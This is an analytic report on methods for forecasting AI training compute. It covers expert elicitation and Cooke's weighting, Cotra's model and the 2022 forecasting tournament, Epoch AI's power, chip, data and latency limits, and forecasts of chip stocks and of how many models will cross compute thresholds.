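Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, prevents a senior colleague from dominating, but experts may see one another's estimates without learning much about the reasons for them. In SHELF, the group agrees on a distribution that represents what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This can produce a well-argued answer, but the result depends on the facilitator, and the agreed distribution can hide dissent. In IDEA, the analyst keeps every expert's estimates from before and after the discussion and can check whether people changed their minds and in which direction.

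How forecasts are pooled can matter as much as the protocol. Suppose one expert expects performance per dollar to improve 4-fold, with a 90% interval of 2 to 8, and another expects 16-fold, with an interval of 8 to 32. Averaging their percentiles on a logarithmic scale gives 8-fold, with an interval of 4 to 16. Averaging their probabilities, which assigns each expert a 50% chance of being right, also gives a median of 8-fold, but with an interval of 2.3 to 27. The narrower interval is appropriate if both experts are interpreting the same evidence with some random error. The wider interval is safer if they disagree about how chips will develop, as with the transistor and power models of clock speed.

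### Cooke's classical model

These averages treat all experts as equally good. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed what is now called the classical model, which weights experts by their performance. Alongside the real questions, the analyst includes roughly ten or more test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't.

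For each test question an expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value falls into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the observed shares s₁ to s₄. The gap between them is:

*gap = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)*

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by bad luck. The analyst can approximate it by looking up 2 × N × gap in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of test questions. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means luck is unlikely to explain the misses.

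An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous intervals, so the model also rewards precision. The analyst sets a background range for each question, wide enough to include every expert's answer. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range that the expert's four bins take up, the information score is:

*information = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃ ÷ r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄ ÷ r₄)*

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and it is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff, here 0.05. Take three invented experts, ten test questions and a background range of three orders of magnitude, with each expert's interval in the middle of the range:

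| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Top of 90% interval ÷ bottom | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 32 | 0.37 | 46% |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 4 | 1.15 | 54% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2 | 1.76 | 0% |

For A, the gap is 0.044, and 2 × 10 × 0.044 = 0.89, which gives the score of 0.83. C sounds the most certain but missed the truth on six of the ten questions, so C gets no weight. B gets slightly more weight than A because B's intervals are much narrower and only somewhat less reliable.

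With only ten questions, however, one result can change an expert's weight a lot. If one more true value had been above A's 95th percentile instead of just below it, A's calibration would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31 and A's weight from 46% to 24%.

This noise is central to a long dispute over whether Cooke's weights beat equal weights. Some people do forecast persistently better than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which tracking accuracy identified people who clearly outperformed the baselines. But early tests of Cooke's model scored the weighted pool on the same questions that had set the weights, which made it look more accurate than it would be on new questions. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen set the weights without some of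 the questions, scored the pool on those, and found no reliable advantage over equal weights.

Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with an analysis of 33 newer studies. They set the experts' weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the pools on the rest. The weighted pool was less well calibrated than the equal-weight pool but about twice as informative, and the product of its two scores was higher in 26 of the 33 studies. That product is Cooke's own measure of success, and a planner who worries more about false precision than about a wide range could accept the same results and still choose equal weights.

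AI compute is a good subject for test questions because companies sometimes disclose a figure that outsiders have been estimating. For example, someone running an elicitation in January 2026 could have asked experts to estimate the number of Trainium2 chips that Amazon disclosed a month later. But questions about the next quarter don't test how well an expert can forecast 2050.

### Cotra's model and the 2022 tournament

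The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on existential risks such as AI and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first submitted their own forecasts and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later stages mixed the two. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, and the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

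Several questions matched inputs to a well-known model of when transformative AI might become affordable. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of the time, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She then forecast how much compute developers could afford for the largest training run in each later year, given chip prices, willingness to spend and more efficient algorithms. In her model, the chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of her estimates of the required compute that are no higher than the forecast for that year.

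Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and left the rest of it unchanged. The ranges in the table come from the medians of their 5th and 95th percentiles:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 |
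| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10 to $70 million |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| **Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050** | **46%** | **20%** | **7% to 32%** |

Multiplying the cost of a run by FLOP per dollar shows how far apart the starting points are:

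*Cotra, 2025: 10⁹ × 3.8 × 10¹⁸ = 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP*

*Superforecasters, 2024: 3.5 × 10⁷ × 7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

By 2050 the gap widens to five orders of magnitude. At Cotra's rates, compute per dollar rises about 1,000-fold from 2025, and spending rises about 500-fold before it reaches the model's cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. That makes about 2 × 10³³ FLOP affordable. At the superforecasters' rates, compute per dollar rises 81-fold and spending 8.5-fold, which makes about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP affordable. The faster algorithms that the superforecasters predict make up only part of the gap.

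A difference that large lowers the probability only from 46% to 20% because Cotra's estimates of the requirement range from the computation in one human lifetime to all the computation done over evolution. Even a huge change in affordable compute passes only some of these estimates. The superforecasters did not forecast this requirement, although the result is very sensitive to it. Hadshar found that, among the inputs they did forecast, the doubling time of spending mattered most.

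Cotra estimated spending by working backwards from what a company could afford, while many of the forecasters started from the cost of current models and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra reasoned that by 2040 an AI company might spend $100 billion on compute for a training run that promised a transformative model, and she linked that figure to spending of $1 billion in 2025. The forecasters had reasonable grounds for a modest multiplier. In 2018 OpenAI had reported that the compute in the largest runs was doubling every few months. One team calculated that on this trend the largest run of 2021 should have cost $0.2 to $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others noted that technology companies were cutting budgets and that developers might run short of training text.

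The same exercise with a second model also produced later dates. The Direct Approach model, which Epoch AI released in 2023, estimates the compute requirement from measured relationships between compute and performance instead of biology. Hadshar replaced its default inputs with the superforecasters' figures, including spending growth of 6.4% to 11% a year instead of 34% to 91%. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38%, and the median year moved from 2036 to 2065. The agreement between the two models is weak confirmation, because both used the same low spending forecasts.

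### Faults in the questions and the evidence

None of the tournament's questions exactly matched the inputs to Cotra's model. Forecasters predicted the retail price of a chip at its release, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts of large buyers, who she thought paid a third to a half as much. This could explain most of the gap in FLOP per dollar. The question on algorithms covered image classification up to 2030, but the model requires an estimate of progress on a far more general task up to 2100. Hadshar lengthened the forecasters' halving time by a factor of 1.7 to allow for this, but the result hardly changed.

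Nobody asked the forecasters for the doubling time of spending, so Hadshar inferred it from two forecasts, $35 million for 2024 and the equivalent of about $300 million for 2050. An error in the first number therefore affects both the starting point and the growth rate. If the true figure for 2024 were $150 million and the 2050 forecast stayed the same, the implied doubling time would rise from 8.4 to 26 years, though forecasters who knew the true figure would surely have raised their 2050 forecast too. Anyone eliciting forecasts for a model should ask experts for the growth rate directly and then show them the level it implies.

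Five of the eight forecasters on one team also based their price forecasts on faulty data. According to the team's summary, many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that the question's description referred to, so they predicted future prices worse than what buyers could already get.

A few current facts can greatly change such an input. Cotra's 2020 report put FLOP per dollar in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷, below the superforecasters' figure. In 2022 she raised it almost tenfold because a newer chip did two to three times as much per dollar, large buyers got two- to threefold discounts, and utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half. Together, these changes multiply to a factor of 6 to 13.5. An engineer who bought chips for a living could quickly have supplied all three facts, and Cotra had written in 2020 that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

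Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each of the key questions, and just five or six of those experts specialised in AI. The experts' first estimates of spending were much higher than the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered their estimates, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Recording only the final consensus, without the private first estimates, would have hidden this shift.

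Some answers also contradicted one another. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. Growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. The experts' medians had the same problem, at 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. A facilitator who compares the answers during the session can ask forecasters to correct such contradictions.

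The survey defined transformative AI by that 15% growth. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 35% by 2070, roughly nine times their direct answer. The 20% for 2050 shows how much Cotra's result depends on her assumptions about prices and spending. It isn't the superforecasters' own forecast of transformative AI, since they evidently didn't accept the rest of the model.

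### How the forecasts turned out

The tournament's first short-range questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises 38 of them but gives no outcome for chip prices or training costs, so we have to use other estimates for those.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, and the question included unreleased models. By this estimate, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. The $40 million is within their range of $10 to $70 million, but it counts only the part of the chips' purchase price that the run used up. Costs calculated from cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average,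 which would put GPT-4 above the range, so the question needed to specify how to calculate cost.

The study also found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Extending that trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about $190 million at the end of 2024 and $460 million a year later. Against that trend, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of five and Cotra was too high by a factor of two to five, depending on which part of 2025 she meant. Cotra had become more doubtful of a $1 billion run by 2025 after technology shares fell in 2022. The superforecasters' figures imply a cost of $300 million in 2050, which the trend would have reached in mid-2025. The trend figures are extrapolations, not measured costs, but no plausible correction to them would account for a 25-year error.

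Hadshar compared both hardware price forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 and found the forecasts already too pessimistic. The outcome was outside the superforecasters' 90% range, and Cotra's higher figure was bound to be closer. The size of the error depends on numerical precision, which isn't specified in the question's headline about the price of "1 GFLOPS with a widely-used processor" (1 GFLOPS is a billion FLOP/s). An H100 at $30,000 costs about 3 cents per GFLOPS at FP16 and 45 cents at FP32.

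The forecasting website Metaculus has had similar trouble with chip prices. Its question *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* drew 47 forecasters and then resolved as "Ambiguous", so nobody learned whether they were right. Another question, *What will be the average top price performance*, had a clear result. It asked for the graphics benchmark points per dollar of the best GPU. For one date, 45 forecasters had a median of 68 and gave only a 2% chance to a value below 40, but the actual value was below 40. They had expected too much progress, whereas the tournament's forecasters expected too little.

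The 38 resolved questions contain errors in both directions too. Four of them concerned AI performance, and both groups underestimated it:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
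| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the actual amount. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so these results give little reason to always trust one over the other.

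Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters again underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin, but the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. An analysis of pooled Metaculus questions on AI progress, published on Open Philanthropy's website, found no evidence of bias in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was mostly close on five benchmarks for AI research tasks, though the forecasters were largely junior AI professionals looking only a year ahead. Shifting every elicited estimate of AI progress upwards would have made these later forecasts worse.

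### Experts compared with statistical models

A pooled judgement takes dozens of hours per person, so it should at least beat a calculation that takes a minute. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two such calculations, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. The medians may have beaten the no-change calculation, but they did not beat the trend calculation.

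Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured the simple rules. Training cost fits neither description, and forecasters had to judge which trend to extend. In 2022, a forecaster could have extended OpenAI's steep trend from 2018 or the flat costs of the following few years, and both forecasts would have been wrong.

Energy technologies provide a cleaner comparison. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) compared past expert elicitations for six of them with actual costs in 2019. They also made forecasts from the data available at the time, using Moore's law and Wright's law with error ranges, much as Farmer and Lafond do. The statistical forecasts were closer to the actual costs overall. Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies, probably because government policy and growing markets changed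 the whole sector. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

The study covers few technologies, and the statistical methods need past cost data, which a new type of chip doesn't have. The study is still a reason to start with the statistical forecast when those data exist and to ask experts what might break the trend. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so their answers are a better reason to move or widen the statistical range than to shrink it.

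The accuracy of long-range judgements is much harder to test. In the tournament, people who did well on the resolved questions held no distinctive views about the risks humanity faces by 2100, so a good short-range record is little help in deciding whose 2050 forecast to believe. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions have held up better than her critics' but that a date in the 2050s for transformative AI now looks about 20 years too late. This is only a current opinion, since transformative AI hasn't arrived.

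### When elicitation adds information

Experts add information when they know something that isn't public. Engineers at an AI company know the utilisation of their own training runs, and a buyer knows the discount in a private contract. The outside experts who corrected Epoch AI's assumption about Google's TPU generations had this kind of knowledge. Experts can also judge events that have no useful historical record, such as a blockade of Taiwan or a change in export controls, though nobody can check their calibration on similar cases.

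An elicitation mostly collects common opinion when the participants have read the same few articles. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the average of 32 people's forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts.

An analyst can find out which of these has happened by asking each expert for the source of the estimate and one fact that would change it. If most of the sources are the same, the analyst should treat the pool as one estimate and check that source directly. Comparing the first private estimates with the trend also helps. Suppose the trend gives a 7-fold improvement over five years and eight experts all answer between 6 and 8. If none of them can name anything beyond the evidence file, they have probably repeated the trend, and their agreement is no reason to narrow its error range. If one of the eight is instead a buyer who answers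 3 because a supplier has just raised its contract prices, that answer deserves more attention than the other seven, and the analyst should ask to see the contract.

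## Forecasting AI compute under several bottlenecks

A trend line or a panel of experts can give a range for one input, such as the number of chips a developer will be able to buy. But a training run needs chips, electricity and data, and the scarcest of them limits its size, so the size of the largest possible run is the lowest of several uncertain limits.

Suppose four limits each have a 50% chance of allowing a run of a certain size. If the limits are independent, the chance that all four allow it is:

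*½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%*

If the limits always rise and fall together, the chance is still 1/2. It could also be below 1/16, for example if money spent on power plants is no longer available for chips.

When several independent limits on a training run are uncertain, a forecaster who reports the lowest of their medians will overestimate the median compute available. For example, four limits might have the same median and bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. A run one standard deviation below that median has an 84% chance of falling within each limit, so it has about a 50% chance of falling within all four (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). The median of the lowest limit is therefore 0.5 orders of magnitude below the shared median, a factor of about three.

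### Epoch AI's four limits for 2030

In *Can scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. The ranges in the table are Epoch AI's 80% intervals. The last column assumes that each range comes from a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale.

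| Limit | Largest run it allows (FLOP) | Middle of the range | Chance of allowing 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 50% |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 80% |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 82% |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 1.7 × 10³¹ | over 99% |

For power, Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of US data-centre capacity and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses, such as web services, would grow 8% a year and take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might have 33% of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which would give the run about 8 GW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. It would use 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 run but only 200 times the power, because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic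 to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long.

The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so small changes in growth have a large effect on it. If total capacity grows 10% a year, AI gets about 12 GW, and if it grows 30%, AI gets about 134 GW. Epoch AI considered that range of growth rates achievable.

For chips, Epoch AI looked at the two slowest steps in production: advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Manufacturers' plans suggested that output would grow 30% to 100% a year. After allowing for better chips and for the share that goes to other companies and uses, Epoch AI estimated a median of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

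The data limit begins with about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. Images and video might add another 400 trillion, though one image could be worth anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens. Epoch AI then applied the "Chinchilla" rule, which calls for 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with six FLOP per parameter and token, this gives:

*training compute = 6 × tokens × (tokens ÷ 20) = 0.3 × tokens²*

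Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute. This is why data has the widest range of the four bottlenecks.

Latency is the delay before the next step of a calculation can start. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the model. A developer with more chips can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches improve the model little. Latency therefore limits the size of a training run that has to finish within nine months, however many chips the developer owns.

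Epoch AI's conclusion of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is the middle of its range for power, the lowest of the four ranges. If the four limits are independent, multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives only a 32% chance that all of them allow a run that large, and the median of the lowest limit is about 10²⁹ FLOP. The claim that such a run is "likely" therefore needs some other support. Epoch AI's best argument is that its power estimate is conservative, because it doesn't count plants that a determined developer could build for itself. Gas and solar plants take under two years to construct, and by 2030 powering the chips would cost only about 40% as much as buying them.

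The limits also aren't independent. Epoch AI used a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power supply and growth in chip production, since anyone investing heavily in chips would also invest in power. If the power and chip limits themselves have that correlation, the chance rises from 32% to about 37%.

Two of its other correlations appear to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasons that developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce, so slow growth in supply should coincide with long training runs. But its table lists positive correlations of 0.5, which pair slow growth with short runs. If the code uses the same sign, the published ranges for power and chips are somewhat too wide.

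### What has changed since 2024

Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI's central path, which started from 3 GW of US capacity at the end of 2023 and implied about 8 GW by mid-2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI uses "tens of gigawatts" worldwide. If that means at least 20 GW, and the US share of this power equals its share of AI chips, which is 72% according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, American AI data centres use at least 14 GW. The 2024 analysis forecast that the largest campuses would reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and one site, New Carlisle in Indiana, already has about 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI.

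Later evidence supports the 2024 analysis's account of what limits chip production. In March 2026, Epoch AI reported that packaging and high-bandwidth memory had limited AI chip production in 2025, but the supply of processor dies had not. The growth rates in the 2024 analysis, combined with its 44% yearly improvement in chips, imply that new computing capacity would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Measured growth was 2.5× a year, in the upper half of that range.

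The data limit may be tighter than Epoch AI assumed. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that such models might need 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would already need 400 trillion tokens. That would lower the data limit 12-fold. The figure is an extrapolation, but Epoch AI had also noted that sparse models could reach the limit with a tenth of the compute or less, and left this out of its estimate. It also left out AI-generated training data, which could raise the limit.

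The share of a company's chips available for one run is the least certain input. Epoch AI based its 80% on the argument that companies should use about as much compute to run last year's models as they used to train them. Other forecasts put the share of AI compute that goes to training at 20% to 40% from 2025 on. A company could still move most of its chips to one run for a few months, but only by serving fewer customers. The 33% that Epoch AI gave the largest company was based on Google, and it also looks high for most developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

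Each change can be put through the same calculation, with the limits independent:

| Change to the 2024 inputs | Chance that all four limits allow 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Twice as much power | 42% |
| No power limit at all | 65% |
| 240 tokens per parameter | 22% |
| 40% of the company's chips for the run instead of 80% | 18% |

Doubling the power raises the chance by only 10 percentage points, because chips and data then limit more of the cases. Halving the share of chips lowers the chance by more, because it reduces both the power and chip limits.

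Grok 4, in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about three times as much as Epoch AI's trend implied for that date. From there, training compute would have to grow 3× a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. No larger public estimate has appeared since. If that means nobody has trained a larger model, compute would have to grow 4.3× a year from November 2026.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

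Chip production was also the starting point for Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, which supports the scenario *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress. Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, about 2.25× a year. He divided this growth into two factors:

*1.35 (computing power per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) ≈ 2.2*

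The 1.35 figure extends a historical trend. Dean got the 1.65 figure by taking the growth he expected in packaging and memory capacity, each doubling every year, and dividing it by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He expected the supply of silicon wafers to become the limit only after 2027, when production growth would fall to about 1.25× a year.

| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's count or an extension of it |
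|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 45 |
| 2027 | 100 | about 108 |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 extend Epoch AI's count, which combines company revenues with estimated prices. They assume that buyers added 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and that additions keep growing 2.5× a year. If additions stay at their 2026 level in 2027, the stock at the end of 2027 will be about 70 million H100-equivalents.

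Dean's forecast has done well so far, but its measured error for 2025 depended on the date of the data. The forecast looked about 20% too high against the first count of just over 15 million, which The Decoder reported in January 2026, but 10% too low against the later count. The two sources also cover slightly different chips, so a difference of 10% means little.

A correct forecast of the total is weaker evidence that the two factors behind it were forecast correctly. Dean's forecast for Nvidia's Rubin chip was too high or too low depending on the numerical precision. He expected the chip to reach 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at FP16, but it reaches 4 × 10¹⁵. At FP8, it is almost nine times as fast as an H100, well above the sixfold gain he projected.

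The last year of the forecast is also less certain than the first two. Dean's forecast growth rises from 2.1× in 2025 to 2.5× in 2027, partly because he assumed that AI systems would be helping to design chips by then. Without that help, production in 2027 would be about 55 million H100-equivalents on his trend, instead of 60 million. The effect is small, so the forecast of the stock doesn't depend much on the rest of the *AI 2027* scenario.

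Dean expected the leading AI company's share of the world's compute to rise from 5% to 20%, which raises the forecast growth in its compute by a factor of 1.5, to about 3.4× a year. The evidence so far suggests that leading companies' share is rising. Dean estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined 11% at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates 20% to 30% for 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. However, both companies depend on investors and customers to keep paying, which can't be predicted from trends in chip production.

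### Decisions as scenarios

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis asked what was technically possible and left open whether anyone would spend roughly $200 billion on the hardware. To forecast an actual run, a planner has to include that decision:

*chance of the run = chance that the limits allow it × chance that someone then pays for it*

If there is a 37% chance that the limits allow it and a 50% chance that someone then pays for it, the chance of both is about 18%. The 50% is invented, but it affects the result as much as the 37%, which is based on engineering.

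Investors' decisions also affect timing. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argue that larger projects take longer from the first decision to the finished product. They expect investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns to build in steps and check what each step earns before paying for the next. Suppose developers start projects at a pace of 5× a year, or ten times larger every 1.4 years, and each tenfold increase adds a year of construction. Finished projects then become ten times larger only every 2.4 years, so they grow 2.6× a year instead of 5×, even if no project is cancelled.

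The delays are likely to lengthen in jumps. According to Epoch AI, a new transformer can take two years to arrive, a grid connection in the US takes about five years on average, and a transmission line takes about ten. A project that outgrows its local power supply can therefore go from a two-year wait to a much longer one.

There is little sign yet of longer lead times at the largest data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But companies planned those sites when projects were smaller, so longer lead times would take a while to affect the record. Delayed openings at sites already under construction would be an earlier sign.

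Export controls hardly affect forecasts of the world's total AI compute, but they could be the most important input to a forecast of China's own capacity. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Even if all of it disappeared, the world total would fall by less than 0.05 orders of magnitude, and other buyers would probably take many of the chips. Within China, Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. Dean assumed that the US would continue to enforce its controls poorly and that China's share would stay near 12%.

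The training pauses of 2026 were a new type of decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training that summer and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. If frontier training compute normally grows 5× a year, a two-week delay makes the largest run on a given date about 6% smaller, and a six-month delay makes it 55% smaller. Neither delay changes the number of installed chips, which the owner can use to serve customers instead.

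Forecasters should give a scenario a probability if someone has to act on the combined forecast and the event is defined clearly enough to check, such as "US export rules will block sales of Nvidia's best chip to China on 31 December 2027". Past cases or experts with relevant knowledge can provide some basis for the number, as with the 10% chance of a bust in the comparison with past investment booms. If forecasters leave the probability out, readers will usually treat the main scenario as certain.

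Forecasters shouldn't assign a probability to a detailed scenario, because each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely. They also shouldn't assign one to a choice that the reader will make. A government deciding whether to tighten export controls needs to know what would happen under each policy, and a forecaster's guess about what it will do doesn't help it decide.

If nobody can defend a particular probability, the planner can ask which probability would change the decision. Suppose a utility would gain $3 billion from a new power line if AI demand arrives and lose $1 billion if it doesn't. Building pays on average if the chance of that demand arriving is above 25%. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 40% or 70% can still agree to build.

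Some scenarios are too open even for that. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* said that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz was unlikely to derail the compute build-out but could slow data centres and investment from the Gulf. This gives planners a direction of change and something to watch. A precise percentage would suggest knowledge nobody had.

### How many models will cross a threshold

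For a regulator, the number of large models can matter more than the size of the largest. Two forecasts from 2025 predict how many models will exceed fixed thresholds of training compute, and they treat uncertainty differently.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total compute available for AI and divide it up:

1. Total compute grows about 4.1× a year. This is an average of Dean's 3.4×, with a weight of three quarters, and a historical rate of 6.3×, with a weight of one quarter.
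2. Training of released models gets 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest model uses between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. Models in each tenfold size range together get about ten times as much compute as those in the range below.

The third step strongly affects the count. If the largest model takes half of the compute, about five or six models can fit within a factor of ten of it. If it takes 5%, about 56 can. Kumar and Manning ran 1,000 simulations. Their 90% interval for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 is 103 to 306, with a median of 165. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148, with a median of 81.

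Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest run and works down. It projects investment, chip performance per dollar and running time, and then spreads smaller models below the largest one in their historical pattern. Its results for 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030 come as three scenarios:

| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run | New notable models per year | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
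|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 528 |

Epoch AI presents the outer scenarios as plausible extremes and doesn't assign them probabilities, so the range of 61 to 528 isn't comparable with a 90% interval. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 GW for training alone, while most forecasts of total AI power in 2030 centre on about 100 GW. Epoch AI had already halved the investment figure after checking it against power.

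The headline numbers seem to agree, with 80 models "by 2028" from Epoch AI and 81 "by the end of 2028" from Kumar and Manning. But Epoch AI's dates refer to the start of the year. Lining up the dates gives a different picture for 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median scenario |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 |
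| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | about 137 (interpolated) |

By the end of 2027, Epoch AI's count is 1.7 times as high as Kumar and Manning's. Much of the gap comes from their different growth rates for training compute. Epoch AI assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6× a year. Kumar and Manning start from 4.1×, but they also assume that the share of compute used for training falls, which reduces the rate to about 3.8×. Over four years, the difference compounds to a factor of two.

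The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Both count models in Epoch AI's database. Kumar and Manning use Dean's growth rate, and Dean took his chip trend from Epoch AI and commented on a draft of Epoch AI's forecast.

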